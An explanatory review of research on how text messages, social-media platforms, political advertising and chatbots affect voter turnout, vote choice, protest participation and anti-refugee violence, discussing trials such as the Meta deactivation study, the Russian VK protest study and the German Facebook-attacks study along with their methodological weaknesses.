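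Trials of text messages elsewhere have had mixed results. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (2024) describes a Finnish experiment in which reminders raised turnout among people aged 18 to 29 by about 0.9 points and also affected others in their households. *Examining voting spillover effects of text message reminders* describes a much larger Swedish trial in which the effect on other household members was negative in one group of voters. The researchers suspect that the reminder led people to vote early and alone instead of taking their family along on election day.

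### Text messages and an early chatbot

Texts from strangers have about the same effect on turnout as Facebook's message. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the non-profit Vote.org ran a trial of such texts with about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (Northeastern Global News), which reported the trial's publication in 2026. Messages that only urged people to vote early led the same number of people to vote sooner.

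VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* summarises evaluations of the 2018 texting, which found an average effect on turnout of 0.26 percentage points, at a cost of about $86 per extra vote. Some texts probably never reached the intended voter. When the evaluators excluded the least reliable phone numbers and the texts that promoted only early voting, the effect rose to 0.42 points.

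Wording seemed to matter in one test but not in a later one. In the first, a text that thanked people for being registered and reminded them that whether they vote is a public record raised turnout by 0.50 percentage points, while the standard message raised it by 0.11, which could be chance. The test included so many messages that one was likely to look good by luck, and the same approach did no better than the standard text in a Mississippi run-off a few weeks later. Texts had no effect on people who were already likely to vote.

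The closest early precedent for AI mobilisation is Resistbot, an automated texting service that people used to write to members of Congress. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, found that a reminder from the bot with polling locations and hours raised its users' turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Trials in 2018 found smaller but statistically significant increases. Resistbot supplied the data and paid Mann less than $2,500, but had no right to review the paper.

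Resistbot's effect of 1.8 points was about seven times that of Vote.org's texts, but conversation may not explain the difference. Resistbot's users had chosen to use a political service and already knew the sender, while Vote.org texted strangers. Resistbot's message was also a simple reminder that an ordinary text could have delivered just as well. To isolate the effect of conversation, a trial would have to send the same people the same information with and without the chance to reply.

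### Changing which candidate people choose

Getting a supporter to vote is easier than getting an opponent to switch. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. It added nine new experiments on personal contact, which greatly increased the amount of evidence, and their average effect was also zero.

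Persuasion can still happen when the average effect is zero. Advertising a few months before an election appeared to work when researchers measured its effect straight away, but the effect had worn off by election day, according to Mother Jones's coverage of the findings. Some campaigns also found persuadable voters by experimenting early. *What Campaigns Need to Know* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the labour group Working America used early trials to decide whom to approach. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

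Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, showing 49 real advertisements to about 34,000 people and asking their opinions immediately afterwards. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and its effect on intended vote was too small to distinguish from chance. The results were similar for attack and positive advertisements, for different parties, and at different stages of the campaign.

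Everyone in those experiments watched the advertisements and had no time to forget them, so inattention and forgetting cannot explain the small effects. But each person saw only one or two advertisements. An American pollster criticized field trials for similarly low exposure, comparing them to giving one group a single potato chip and then checking whether its health had suffered.

### A whole advertising campaign

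Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) answered this complaint by testing a much larger dose of advertising in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media advertisements meant to turn voters in five battleground states against Donald Trump. It targeted 2 million people it considered persuadable, most of whom paid little attention to politics, and withheld the advertisements from a random control group. The average person in the treatment group received 754 advertisements.

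Average turnout barely changed, falling by an estimated 0.06 percentage points (95% interval −0.30 to 0.17). The trial therefore rules out an average increase of 0.2 points or more.

That average may hide two opposite effects. The campaign raised turnout by 0.4 points (standard error 0.2) among people a statistical model scored as leaning towards Joe Biden, and lowered it by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3) among those scored as leaning towards Trump. Neither estimate is reliable on its own, but the 0.7-point difference between them is barely statistically significant (95% interval from 0 to 1.4).

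Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to divide people by party registration but lacked it for 72% of them, so they used the model's scores instead. This is a reasonable substitute, but the resulting comparison deserves more caution than one planned in advance.

Taken at face value, the two effects amount to about 1,800 extra voters who leaned towards Biden and 1,300 fewer who leaned towards Trump. That is a small return on $8.9 million, and not enough to decide any of the five states, since even the closest, Arizona, was decided by more than 10,000 votes. But the trial measured only turnout, so the estimate excludes any people the advertisements may have led to switch candidates, and each person who switches changes the margin by two votes.

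### Leaving Facebook and Instagram before an election

Researchers can also measure a platform's influence by paying people to stop using it. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The team included academics and researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. A random 27% of participants received $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the presidential election. The others received $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the comparison covers the last five weeks.

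Deactivating Facebook or Instagram had no detectable effect on turnout, and the 95% intervals exclude changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Deactivation did reduce a combined measure of political participation, by 0.167 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.090 for Instagram. Most of this reduction was in two online activities, posting about politics and signing petitions.

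Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump. Allcott and colleagues scored participants 1 if they reported voting for Trump, −1 if they reported voting for Biden, and 0 otherwise. Deactivating Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, with a 95% interval of −0.046 to −0.005. A switch from Trump to Biden changes a person's score by 2, so the estimate is equivalent to 13 people in every 1,000 switching, and the interval excludes more than 23.

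There are good reasons to doubt that result. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, the effect narrowly missed the threshold they had set in advance. Participants' ratings of Trump also hardly changed. Given the usual relationship between ratings and votes, that change would predict a fall of only about 0.008 in the score. Votes for Trump were also self-reported, whereas the turnout result held up in official records.

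The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate their accounts. Weighting made the sample resemble Facebook's regular users in characteristics such as party and education, but it cannot show how people who would refuse $150 to leave Facebook would have behaved without it.

### Removing political advertisements

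*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports a companion trial that removed only political advertisements. The trial randomised 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks before the same election, some of them saw other advertisements in place of political ones, without knowing what had changed. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week.

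The trial detected no effect on turnout, vote choice, donations or political attitudes. For self-reported turnout, the 95% intervals exclude changes of more than about 0.7 percentage points. (The article prints this limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but it codes turnout as 0 or 1, so 0.0069 means 0.69 points.) Official records give a much wider interval for the effect of seeing the advertisements on Facebook, from a 3.2-point decrease in turnout to a 1.3-point increase.

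This trial provides less evidence about persuasion than its size suggests, because campaigns mostly were not trying to persuade. Fundraising advertisements made up 46% of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users in the control group saw, and persuasion advertisements made up 26%. Democrats and Republicans each mainly saw their own party's advertisements.

A trial can also find no detectable effect from advertising that is well worth buying. Allcott and colleagues calculated that $1,000 of extra presidential advertising on Facebook gained a party at most 30 net votes. An earlier study estimated that television advertising gained about six votes per $1,000. The Facebook trial is therefore consistent with advertising there being anywhere from useless to five times as cost-effective as television.

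The table compares turnout effects across the trials. The intervals for the Meta studies are wide enough to include an effect as large as that of Facebook's election-day message.

| Trial | Treatment | Effect on turnout (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and colleagues | Message with friends' faces, 2010 | +0.39 | about 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Jones and colleagues | Banner and posts in the feed, 2012 | +0.24 | 0.03 to 0.44 |
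| Aggarwal and colleagues | Eight months of advertisements, 2020 | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.17 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Five weeks without Facebook or Instagram, 2020 | close to zero | within about 1.6 of zero |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks of political advertisements on Facebook, compared with none, 2020 | −0.9 | −3.2 to 1.3 |

### Twitter and the Republican vote

Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz reached a different conclusion about a platform's long-run influence in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (2024). They estimated that having 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020.

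The instrument was a burst of early sign-ups around the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2007. Twitter, then a year old and little known, promoted itself there, and its use rose sharply. Some festivalgoers joined and kept using it at home, where their friends joined too. Counties that happened to have more of these early users still had more Twitter users years later.

To identify those counties, the researchers counted the festival's Twitter followers who had joined the platform in the month of the festival, and controlled for followers who had joined earlier. Two counties with equal interest in the festival and in new technology could still differ in how many people happened to sign up that month.

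The instrument did not predict how counties had voted before Twitter existed, which was an important check on its validity. Twitter had little effect on congressional elections or on the presidential elections of 2008 and 2012. The researchers' explanation is that content on Twitter leaned liberal and was especially hostile to Trump, which turned voters with moderate views against him.

That pattern may also have arisen because people who went to a technology and music festival in 2007 came from places where voters would have disliked Trump in 2016 even without Twitter. Earlier elections cannot fully rule this out, because Trump wasn't on the ballot. Comparing early sign-ups with slightly later ones makes this explanation less likely, but the result depends on the timing of sign-ups being close to random.

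### Russian accounts in 2016

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied something much narrower, exposure to Twitter accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 campaign. They linked repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans to the accounts each respondent followed, and used those accounts to work out which posts could have appeared in the respondents' feeds.

About 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and exposure was highest among strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Trump. People saw far more posts from ordinary news media and politicians than from these accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

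The study did not assign exposure at random, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. It covers only direct exposure on one platform, which leaves out any effect the operation had through news coverage or through the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. Its sample was too small to detect a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point, which was enough to decide three states that year. It does show that the operation mostly failed to reach people who might change their vote.

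The Acronym trial gives some idea of what the advertising part of the Russian effort could have achieved. Russia spent about $150,000 on Facebook advertisements in 2016, roughly one-sixtieth of Acronym's budget. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that the Russian advertisements could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to affect the election's outcome.

### How the short trials and the Twitter study can both be right

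The effect per user in the Twitter study is much larger than any effect in the trials. In a county where a fifth of adults use Twitter, 10% more users means two more for every 100 adults. If Trump's share then falls by 0.2 points, that is equivalent to one in ten of the additional users switching from Trump to his opponent. The uncertain estimate from the Facebook deactivation trial is equivalent to about one in 77 users switching.

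Length of exposure could explain part of the gap. People in counties that adopted Twitter early had up to nine years of exposure before the 2016 election, while the deactivation trial covered five weeks at the end of a campaign. Someone who leaves Facebook in late September may still be influenced by what they read there before. Most people had made up their minds by then, although about 20% of the control group reported voting differently from what they had planned in September.

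A county comparison also counts effects on people who never use the platform. If a Twitter user talks a neighbour out of voting for Trump, the county result includes that vote. Participants in the deactivation trial still had friends on Facebook and watched news programmes that covered what happened there, so the trial measured the effect of one person leaving Facebook while others stayed. If effects on voting spread between friends even half as strongly as Bond and colleagues estimated, this difference between the methods would matter a lot.

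The two studies also concern different content. The deactivation trial offers weak evidence that Facebook helped Trump, while the Twitter study suggests that Twitter hurt him. A platform's effect on an election depends on who uses it and what they post. In advertising trials, the two parties' messages may largely offset each other, in which case removing both at once would change little even if each was effective.

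The Twitter estimate may still be too high because its instrument captured something else about those counties, but the trials do not show that it is. They put tight limits on the effect of a message or a few weeks of exposure late in an American presidential race, and provide little evidence about the effect of what a whole community reads over ten years.

### When small effects decide elections

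The 2000 presidential election came down to 537 votes in Florida, and the arrival of Fox News may have decided it. An effect of a few tenths of a percentage point can change a result that close, but only if it favours one side. A reminder to vote sent to everyone brings out both candidates' supporters, and most of the extra votes cancel out.

Suppose a platform has 3 million users of voting age in a state and shows all of them a message that raises turnout by 0.3 points. That produces 9,000 extra voters. If they split 52 to 48, the leading candidate gains a net 360 votes. If the platform shows the message only to the 1.5 million users who support one candidate, it produces 4,500 extra voters, and that candidate gains all 4,500 votes. Recipients would see an ordinary reminder to vote and could not tell from it who had not received one.

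In a close race, selectively mobilising one side's supporters is a more realistic threat than changing many voters' minds. It requires no false claims. At Vote.org's cost of about $86 per extra vote, 5,000 votes would cost around $430,000. In practice a campaign would pay more, because it would soon run out of supporters who are both easy to reach and unsure whether they will vote. The other side can do the same, so the advantage goes to whoever has better data or controls the platform.

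Small effects also matter more where voters know less about the candidates. Voters are hard to persuade in presidential general elections because nearly all of them have a party and hear about the race constantly. Party plays a smaller role in primaries and local elections, and voters hear less about them. Allcott and colleagues compare their study with earlier ones, including a trial of Facebook advertisements about the performance of Mexican mayors' governments. The estimated effect in that trial was 23 votes per 1,000 advertisements seen, compared with less than one in the 2020 American election, although the Mexican estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

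AI persuasion is also easiest to try in local and judicial races. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that groups supporting a candidate for the state's Supreme Court used an AI assistant to text undecided voters. Scientific American described experiments in which chatbots arguing for a presidential candidate moved stated preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. If even a tenth of such a shift lasted until polling day, it could decide a race as close as Florida's, provided the chatbot reached enough voters and the other side did not use one too.

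## Effects on protest

Unlike a vote, which counts the same whether or not the neighbours vote, a protest achieves little if only one person turns up, and that person risks arrest. The decision to go therefore depends partly on who else is going. Social media can change that decision by making more people angry with a government and by helping people who are already angry agree on a time and place.

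### The classmates of VK's founder

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies the protests that followed Russia's parliamentary election of 4 December 2011. Videos of ballot-stuffing spread online, but most traditional media, which the state largely controlled, ignored them. The following weekend people protested in cities across the country. This gave the researchers many cities to compare, whereas most protest movements concentrate in one place, such as Tahrir Square in Cairo.

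The study covers 625 cities of more than 20,000 people, leaving out Moscow and Saint Petersburg. It tests whether VKontakte (VK), a site much like Facebook, increased protest in cities where it had more users. Simply comparing cities cannot show this, because people choose whether to join VK.

The instrument came from VK's first weeks. Pavel Durov launched the site in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students to join through a university forum. He approved every account himself until registration opened to the public in November. Most of the first users were therefore students at the university, and friends and relatives in their home cities joined sooner than people elsewhere. A social network is more useful when more of your friends are on it, so these cities kept their lead in VK use for years.

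Cities that send many students to an elite university differ from those that send few, so the researchers did not rely on each city's total number of students. They separately counted students born within two years of Durov, students three to seven years older than him, and students three to seven years younger. They then compared cities that had sent similar numbers of older and younger students but different numbers of students around Durov's age. The groups were small, with fewer than 40 students from any city but one, so chance could easily make one group a few students larger than the next.

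A city with 10% more of Durov's contemporaries had about 1.4% more VK users in summer 2011, according to corrected figures the researchers later published. The numbers of older and younger students had no detectable effect.

### More protests, probably small ones

The table gives the estimated effects of having 10% more VK users in a city, before and after the correction.

| Outcome | Original estimate | Corrected estimate | 95% interval (corrected) |
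|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a protest | +4.6 points | +4.3 points | 1.6 to 11.6 |
| Number of protesters | +19% | +18% | about 1% to 50% |
| Vote share of the ruling party, 2011 | +2.6 points | +1.9 points | 0.02 to 6.4 |
| Vote share of Vladimir Putin, 2012 | +1.5 points | +1.0 points | 0.02 to 3.4 |
| Share of people who would consider protesting | −2.7 points | −1.6 points | −3.9 to 0.8 |

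An increase of 4.3 points is large because only 13.4% of the cities in the analysis had a protest that weekend. (That is about 84 cities, although the article's text gives 133.) In cities with a protest, only about 0.4% of residents took part.

The study is better evidence that VK led to protests in cities that would otherwise have had none than that it made existing protests bigger. Most cities had no protesters, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of the number of protesters plus one, which rises sharply when a city goes from none to a few dozen. If VK had caused new protests of about 60 people each and left existing ones unchanged, that alone would produce the estimated 18% increase in protesters.

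Several placebo tests support the design. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed, whether in the last years of the Soviet Union, in the labour disputes of 1997 to 2002, or in 2005. It also did not predict earlier election results. Of 39 tests on those results, one was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. The researchers also repeated the first step with 62 other Russian universities. Only four of them showed a stronger link between students of Durov's age and VK use than his own university did, and two of those four were also in Saint Petersburg.

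These tests are less decisive than they sound. The estimates for the size of earlier protests are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in 2011. The researchers also ran the tests with the faulty data and did not publish new versions.

### Doubts about the instrument

Durov's contemporaries may have affected protest in ways other than through VK. By 2011 they were in their mid to late twenties, and some had probably gone home with political ideas and contacts from Saint Petersburg. The younger students offer a partial check, since they were also old enough to protest. Their numbers had no detectable effect on protest, but the difference between the two groups' effects could be due to chance.

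Even a slight direct influence of the students on protest would distort the estimate of VK's effect a lot. That estimate is the students' effect on protest divided by their effect on VK use. Because their effect on VK use is only 0.14, dividing by it multiplies any direct influence by about seven.

That could be one reason the estimate is eight times as large as the plain correlation between VK use and protest, which is about half a percentage point for 10% more users. The researchers give two other explanations. People who joined VK may already have been less inclined to protest, perhaps because they had higher incomes, which would hide part of VK's effect in a plain comparison. Or VK may have had a larger effect in the cities where Durov's contemporaries did most to spread it.

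The protest data come from news reports, and journalists may have been more likely to hear about a small protest if people had discussed it on VK. The researchers reply that the effect was larger in bigger cities, where journalists would rarely miss a protest.

The most serious doubt comes from the correction. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova explain in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) that 58 of the 625 cities had the wrong coordinates, which distorted two control variables, the straight-line distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the instrument stopped working. A 10% increase in Durov's contemporaries now predicted only 0.3% more VK users. The F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength and should be above 10 by a common rule of thumb, fell from 11 to 0.7.

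The researchers blame the 0.98 correlation between the two corrected distances, which can make the results unstable when the analysis includes both. They prefer to use driving distances, which raises the F-statistic to 14.4 and gives the corrected figures in the table. Results also stay close to the original ones when the analysis uses only the straight-line distance to Saint Petersburg, or when it keeps both distances but adds random noise to that one.

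This explanation may be right, but the noise test cannot show whether it is. When two control variables are nearly identical, the effect of either is usually hard to detect. Here, however, both distances strongly predicted VK use, in opposite directions. VK was more popular in cities that were close to Saint Petersburg relative to their distance from Moscow, and those cities may also have sent more students to Saint Petersburg. Random noise would obscure this pattern whether or not it was important.

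Cities that had sent more of Durov's contemporaries to the university protested more in 2011, and correcting the straight-line distances did not weaken this link. However, the evidence that VK was the reason depends on the choice of distances.

### Support for the government rose as well

Support for the government seems to have risen where VK was popular, which is evidence against the idea that VK led to protests by turning people against the government. VK's estimated effects on votes for the ruling party and for Putin are both positive, although their intervals only just exclude zero. In a survey of 30,669 city residents in the weeks before the 2011 election, people in cities with more VK users were more likely to say that the government's work was good and getting better, and no more likely to give it the lowest rating.

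Posts on VK before the election were mostly neutral about politics, and many were jokes or funny stories about the country's leaders. Anyone predicting VK's effect on protest from the survey would have expected no increase, or even a decrease.

Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly made protests easier to organise. People in 87 cities set up VK groups or events to organise them. The effect on protest was stronger in larger cities, where it is harder to organise people without such a tool, while the effect on votes did not vary with city size. VK use had no visible relationship with protest until about a quarter of a city's residents had joined, as one would expect if a protest needs a minimum number of people who can reach each other.

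The researchers also tested whether cities had less protest when their users were split between Facebook and the other network. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, so people could learn about it equally well on either, but a split made organising harder. The researchers measured the split as the chance that two randomly chosen users in a city belonged to different networks. Among cities of more than 100,000 people, those where this chance was 13 percentage points higher had 37% fewer protesters and were 7.5 percentage points less likely to have a protest. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not recalculate it after the correction. They found no clear pattern in smaller cities.

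The main weakness in the case for coordination is that the survey took place before the election, while most of the news about fraud came after it. VK could have left people fairly content with the government in November and then shown them videos in December that made them furious. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but answer that the protesters' complaints went beyond fraud and that VK still increased support for the ruling party in 2016. After the correction, however, the 2016 effect could be due to chance. The evidence against gradual persuasion over months is therefore stronger than the evidence against sudden anger over a few days of shocking news.

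A 2023 chapter, also called *Social media and protest participation*, warns that the findings may not apply elsewhere. The 2011 protests surprised the Russian government. The security service asked Durov to block opposition groups, some with more than 30,000 subscribers, and he refused. A government that expects protests can censor the platform or fill it with its own messages. Easier coordination also helps people with worse aims. *Social Media and Xenophobia*, by Petrova, Bursztyn and colleagues, linked VK to ethnic hate crime.

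### Mobile phones and recessions in Africa

Much simpler technology can also make protest more likely. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, matched maps of mobile phone coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of where people protested. Most of the networks were 2G, which people used for calls and text messages, with no feed or recommendation algorithm.

They used lightning as an instrument for mobile coverage. Frequent strikes damage phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in places with more storms. Storms could affect protest in other ways, for example through farming, but lightning had no relationship with protest in periods without mobile coverage.

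Phone coverage increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. According to the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, when a country's growth rate fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the source of the protest data. The effect was strongest in cities, in countries that were not democracies, and where the state controlled the traditional media.

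Phones also make it easier for journalists to hear about a protest, which could inflate counts based on news reports. But the researchers found similar results in surveys that asked people whether they had protested. Those surveys also suggest that information and coordination each account for about half of the effect, so information appears to play a bigger role in the African evidence than in the Russian study.

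People in both places had another reason to protest, a stolen election in one and a recession in the other. The studies provide little evidence on whether a network could produce unrest in a population with no serious grievance, the scenario described in some warnings about online manipulation.

### How one person can decide the size of a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows why a crowd's behavior is hard to predict from the opinions of the people in it. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must join a riot before that person will. The risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Thresholds differ because people differ in how much they want to riot and how much they fear arrest.

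In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as one troublemaker among solid citizens.

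In general, the share of people rioting at the next moment equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the share rioting now:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of people rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or less. The crowd stops growing when F(r(t)) = r(t).

The result can be just as sensitive when thresholds follow a bell curve. If the average threshold is 25% and the standard deviation is 12 points, the formula predicts that about 4% of the crowd will riot. If the average stays at 25% but the standard deviation rises to 13 points, it predicts that nearly everyone will.

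An online message that changed the mind of one person in a hundred would not show up in any survey, yet it could turn a riot of one into a riot of 100 if it reached the right person. A message that made most people a little more willing to riot could also achieve nothing, if nobody was willing to be the second to join. Since nobody can measure people's thresholds for joining in advance, a propagandist could not choose which of these outcomes to produce, although one who tried often enough in enough places might eventually succeed by luck.

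The model also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing and that a bigger crowd always makes people more willing to join. Research on real protests casts doubt on both assumptions.

### Friends, strangers and the size of the crowd

People mostly learn about others' plans from those they are connected to. Jennifer Larson, Jonathan Nagler and colleagues (2019) studied this at the march in Paris on 11 January 2015, after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. They used the locations attached to tweets to identify people at the march, and compared them with similar Twitter users who could have gone but did not. They then mapped the connections around both groups, a network of 130 million accounts.

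The marchers were more closely connected to one another than the people who stayed away, both directly and through shared contacts. They also had more mutual follows. This fits the idea that people go when they see their contacts going. But friends also tend to have similar politics, and nobody assigned the ties at random, so the marchers might have gone even without these ties. Few people attach a location to their tweets, and those who do may be unusual.

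Two experiments in Hong Kong did use random assignment. In the first, Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues (2019) asked university students whether they planned to join the democracy movement's march in July 2016 and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of the other students in the study planned to go. Afterwards they asked all the students whether they had gone.

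Students who learned that more people were going than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer were going became more likely to. This is the opposite of Granovetter's example of a crowd in a square, where people become more likely to join in as others do. The most likely explanation is free-riding, since a student who wants the movement to succeed has less reason to give up a day if plenty of others will be there. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) reports a field experiment that found the same tendency in climate protests.

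These findings do not refute the threshold model in general. The Hong Kong march was a peaceful annual event with little risk of arrest at the time, so a larger crowd would not have made protesters much safer. In a riot, or under a government that shoots protesters, the safety of a large crowd could easily matter more than the temptation to stay at home. The students also reported their own attendance, and they all came from one university. But the experiment shows that news of a large crowd can reduce turnout, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to start a protest by exaggerating its size, for example with fake supporters made by AI.

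In the second experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2021) studied what happens after someone has protested once. They paid some students to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march, which required them to attend. They also varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer.

A year later, the students who had received the one-time offer were more likely to attend the next march, when nobody paid them, if enough of their fellow students had received it too. The offer had no detectable effect on later attendance among students who had received it mostly alone.

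The two experiments are compatible because a large turnout of strangers makes each additional person less necessary, while friends who go together have a reason to go again. A chatbot that talks to each user separately resembles the case in which few fellow students received the offer. A chatbot that connected like-minded users would be more like the case in which the effect lasted.

### Rallies organised from Saint Petersburg

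The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation whose Twitter accounts had no measurable effect on voting, is the clearest example of a covert online operation that tried to get people to attend street protests. Its staff posed as American activists on Facebook, announced rallies in American cities and recruited Americans to help. According to a US indictment, they paid one person to build a cage on a truck for a pro-Trump rally in Florida in August 2016, and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform.

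In January 2018 Facebook gave the Senate Intelligence Committee figures on 129 events that the agency's pages had created between 2015 and 2017. About 338,300 accounts had seen the events, about 62,500 had marked that they would attend, and another 25,800 had marked that they were interested. Facebook had no data on whether the events took place or how many people came.

Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference describes dozens of rallies, some of which seem to have drawn few people or none, while others drew hundreds. If everyone who clicked "going" had gone, the average event would have had more than 480 participants. A few popular events probably account for many of the clicks, so the average is a poor guide to any one rally, but the reports of near-empty events show that few of the people who click may actually attend.

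The best-known rally took place in Houston in May 2016. One of the agency's pages called a protest outside an Islamic centre against the "Islamization" of Texas, and another called a rally in support of Muslims at the same place and time. According to press reports, about a dozen people joined the first protest and several times as many counter-protested. Some of the counter-protesters may have come because they had heard about the first protest, not because of the agency's second page.

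The largest crowd gathered in New York on 12 November 2016, four days after the presidential election, when thousands of people joined a march against Donald Trump that one of the agency's pages had advertised. Tens of thousands of Americans were protesting that week without Russian help, and many of the marchers would probably have joined a different protest without this one. The agency may have chosen the time and place of a protest without adding many protesters.

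Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities using attendance figures alone. The figures also don't show whether the agency changed anyone's opinions, since a rally mostly attracts people who already agree with it. To estimate how many people protested because of the agency, researchers would need to know how many protested in similar cities where it announced no rallies.

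## Effects on violence

Research on violence also relies on comparing places, because nobody can run a trial that tries to make people violent. Experiments have to measure milder outcomes, which can suggest the wrong direction for the effect on violence. In laboratory experiments, violent films make people more aggressive. But in a 2009 study of real crime figures, the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna found less violent crime when more people were watching violent films, probably because some potential offenders were in the cinema.

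### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

The best-known study of social media and violence is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* by Müller and Schwarz (2019), who also co-wrote the study of Twitter and voting. It covers 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 German municipalities between January 2015 and February 2017, when about a million refugees arrived. Two-thirds were cases of damage to refugee housing, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson.

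Facebook did not publish how many users each municipality had, so Müller and Schwarz counted people who had been active on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), an anti-immigration party, and whose location was public. They found about eight such people in the average municipality. They measured weekly anti-refugee talk online by counting posts on the same page that contained the German word for refugee. The weekly count ranged from 2 to 259.

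Neither measure shows much by itself. Towns with many AfD users may simply have more people who hate refugees, and weeks with many posts may be weeks when refugees are in the news. Müller and Schwarz therefore tested whether the gap in attacks between high-use and low-use towns widened in weeks with more posts. In simplified form, their equation is:

attacks per refugee = β × (local AfD page users per person × national refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect

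The town effect controls for everything about a town that stayed the same over the two years, and the week effect controls for anything that changed attacks equally across the country. β measures how much the gap widened.

Müller and Schwarz compared two cities one standard deviation apart in AfD page use, such as Bochum and Hannover. Between a quiet week and a busy one, with about 123 more posts about refugees, attacks rose more in the city with more users. The additional increase equaled 35% of the average attack rate. Posts on the same page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link was also weaker in weeks when Brexit, Trump's election or the European football championship took up people's attention.

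This still doesn't isolate Facebook's effect, because people who are active on the AfD's page might react more strongly to news about refugees wherever they see it. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at what happened when people lost access. They identified 313 cases of a municipality having a severe internet outage in a given week, and eight major nationwide Facebook outages. Attacks were 70% below average during the internet outages and about 40% below average in the weeks of the Facebook outages. In both cases, the extra attacks associated with Facebook use in busy weeks disappeared.

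### How much the outages can show

The result for internet outages rests on very few attacks. The average municipality had one attack every 149 weeks, so 313 outage weeks at that rate would contain only about two. Even if outages had no effect, there would be no attacks in those weeks about one time in eight. Müller and Schwarz's analysis also accounts for refugee numbers, Facebook use and weekly posts. When they assigned 313 imaginary outages at random 500 times, 97% of the results were weaker than the real one, so the result is unlikely to be luck, though the chance is not negligible.

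The estimated effect of internet outages is also suspiciously large. Losing access to Facebook should at most cancel the extra attacks associated with using it. The estimate is more than five times the size needed to cancel them, although its margin of error extends almost down to that size.

The evidence from the Facebook outages avoids the problem of small counts, because Germany had about 30 attacks a week. But there were only eight outages, and the number of attacks varied a lot from week to week even without one. Outages in those years typically lasted hours rather than days, and it is hard to see how a few hours without Facebook could prevent 40% of a week's attacks.

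### The critics and the replies

An earlier draft became famous in August 2018, when the *New York Times* reported that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), that Facebook posts and attacks could both be responses to the same events. For example, both rose sharply after groups of men sexually assaulted women in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015.

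Carlo Schwarz replied that the study compares places with similar levels of right-wing support (Tidey 2018, *High Facebook usage linked to anti-refugee attacks in Germany*). The 2019 draft supports this reply. Once the analysis included AfD page users, a town's share of AfD voters did not predict a larger rise in attacks in busy weeks. But people who post on a party's page are probably more committed than people who only vote for it, so the towns with more page users could still be the ones with the most determined activists.

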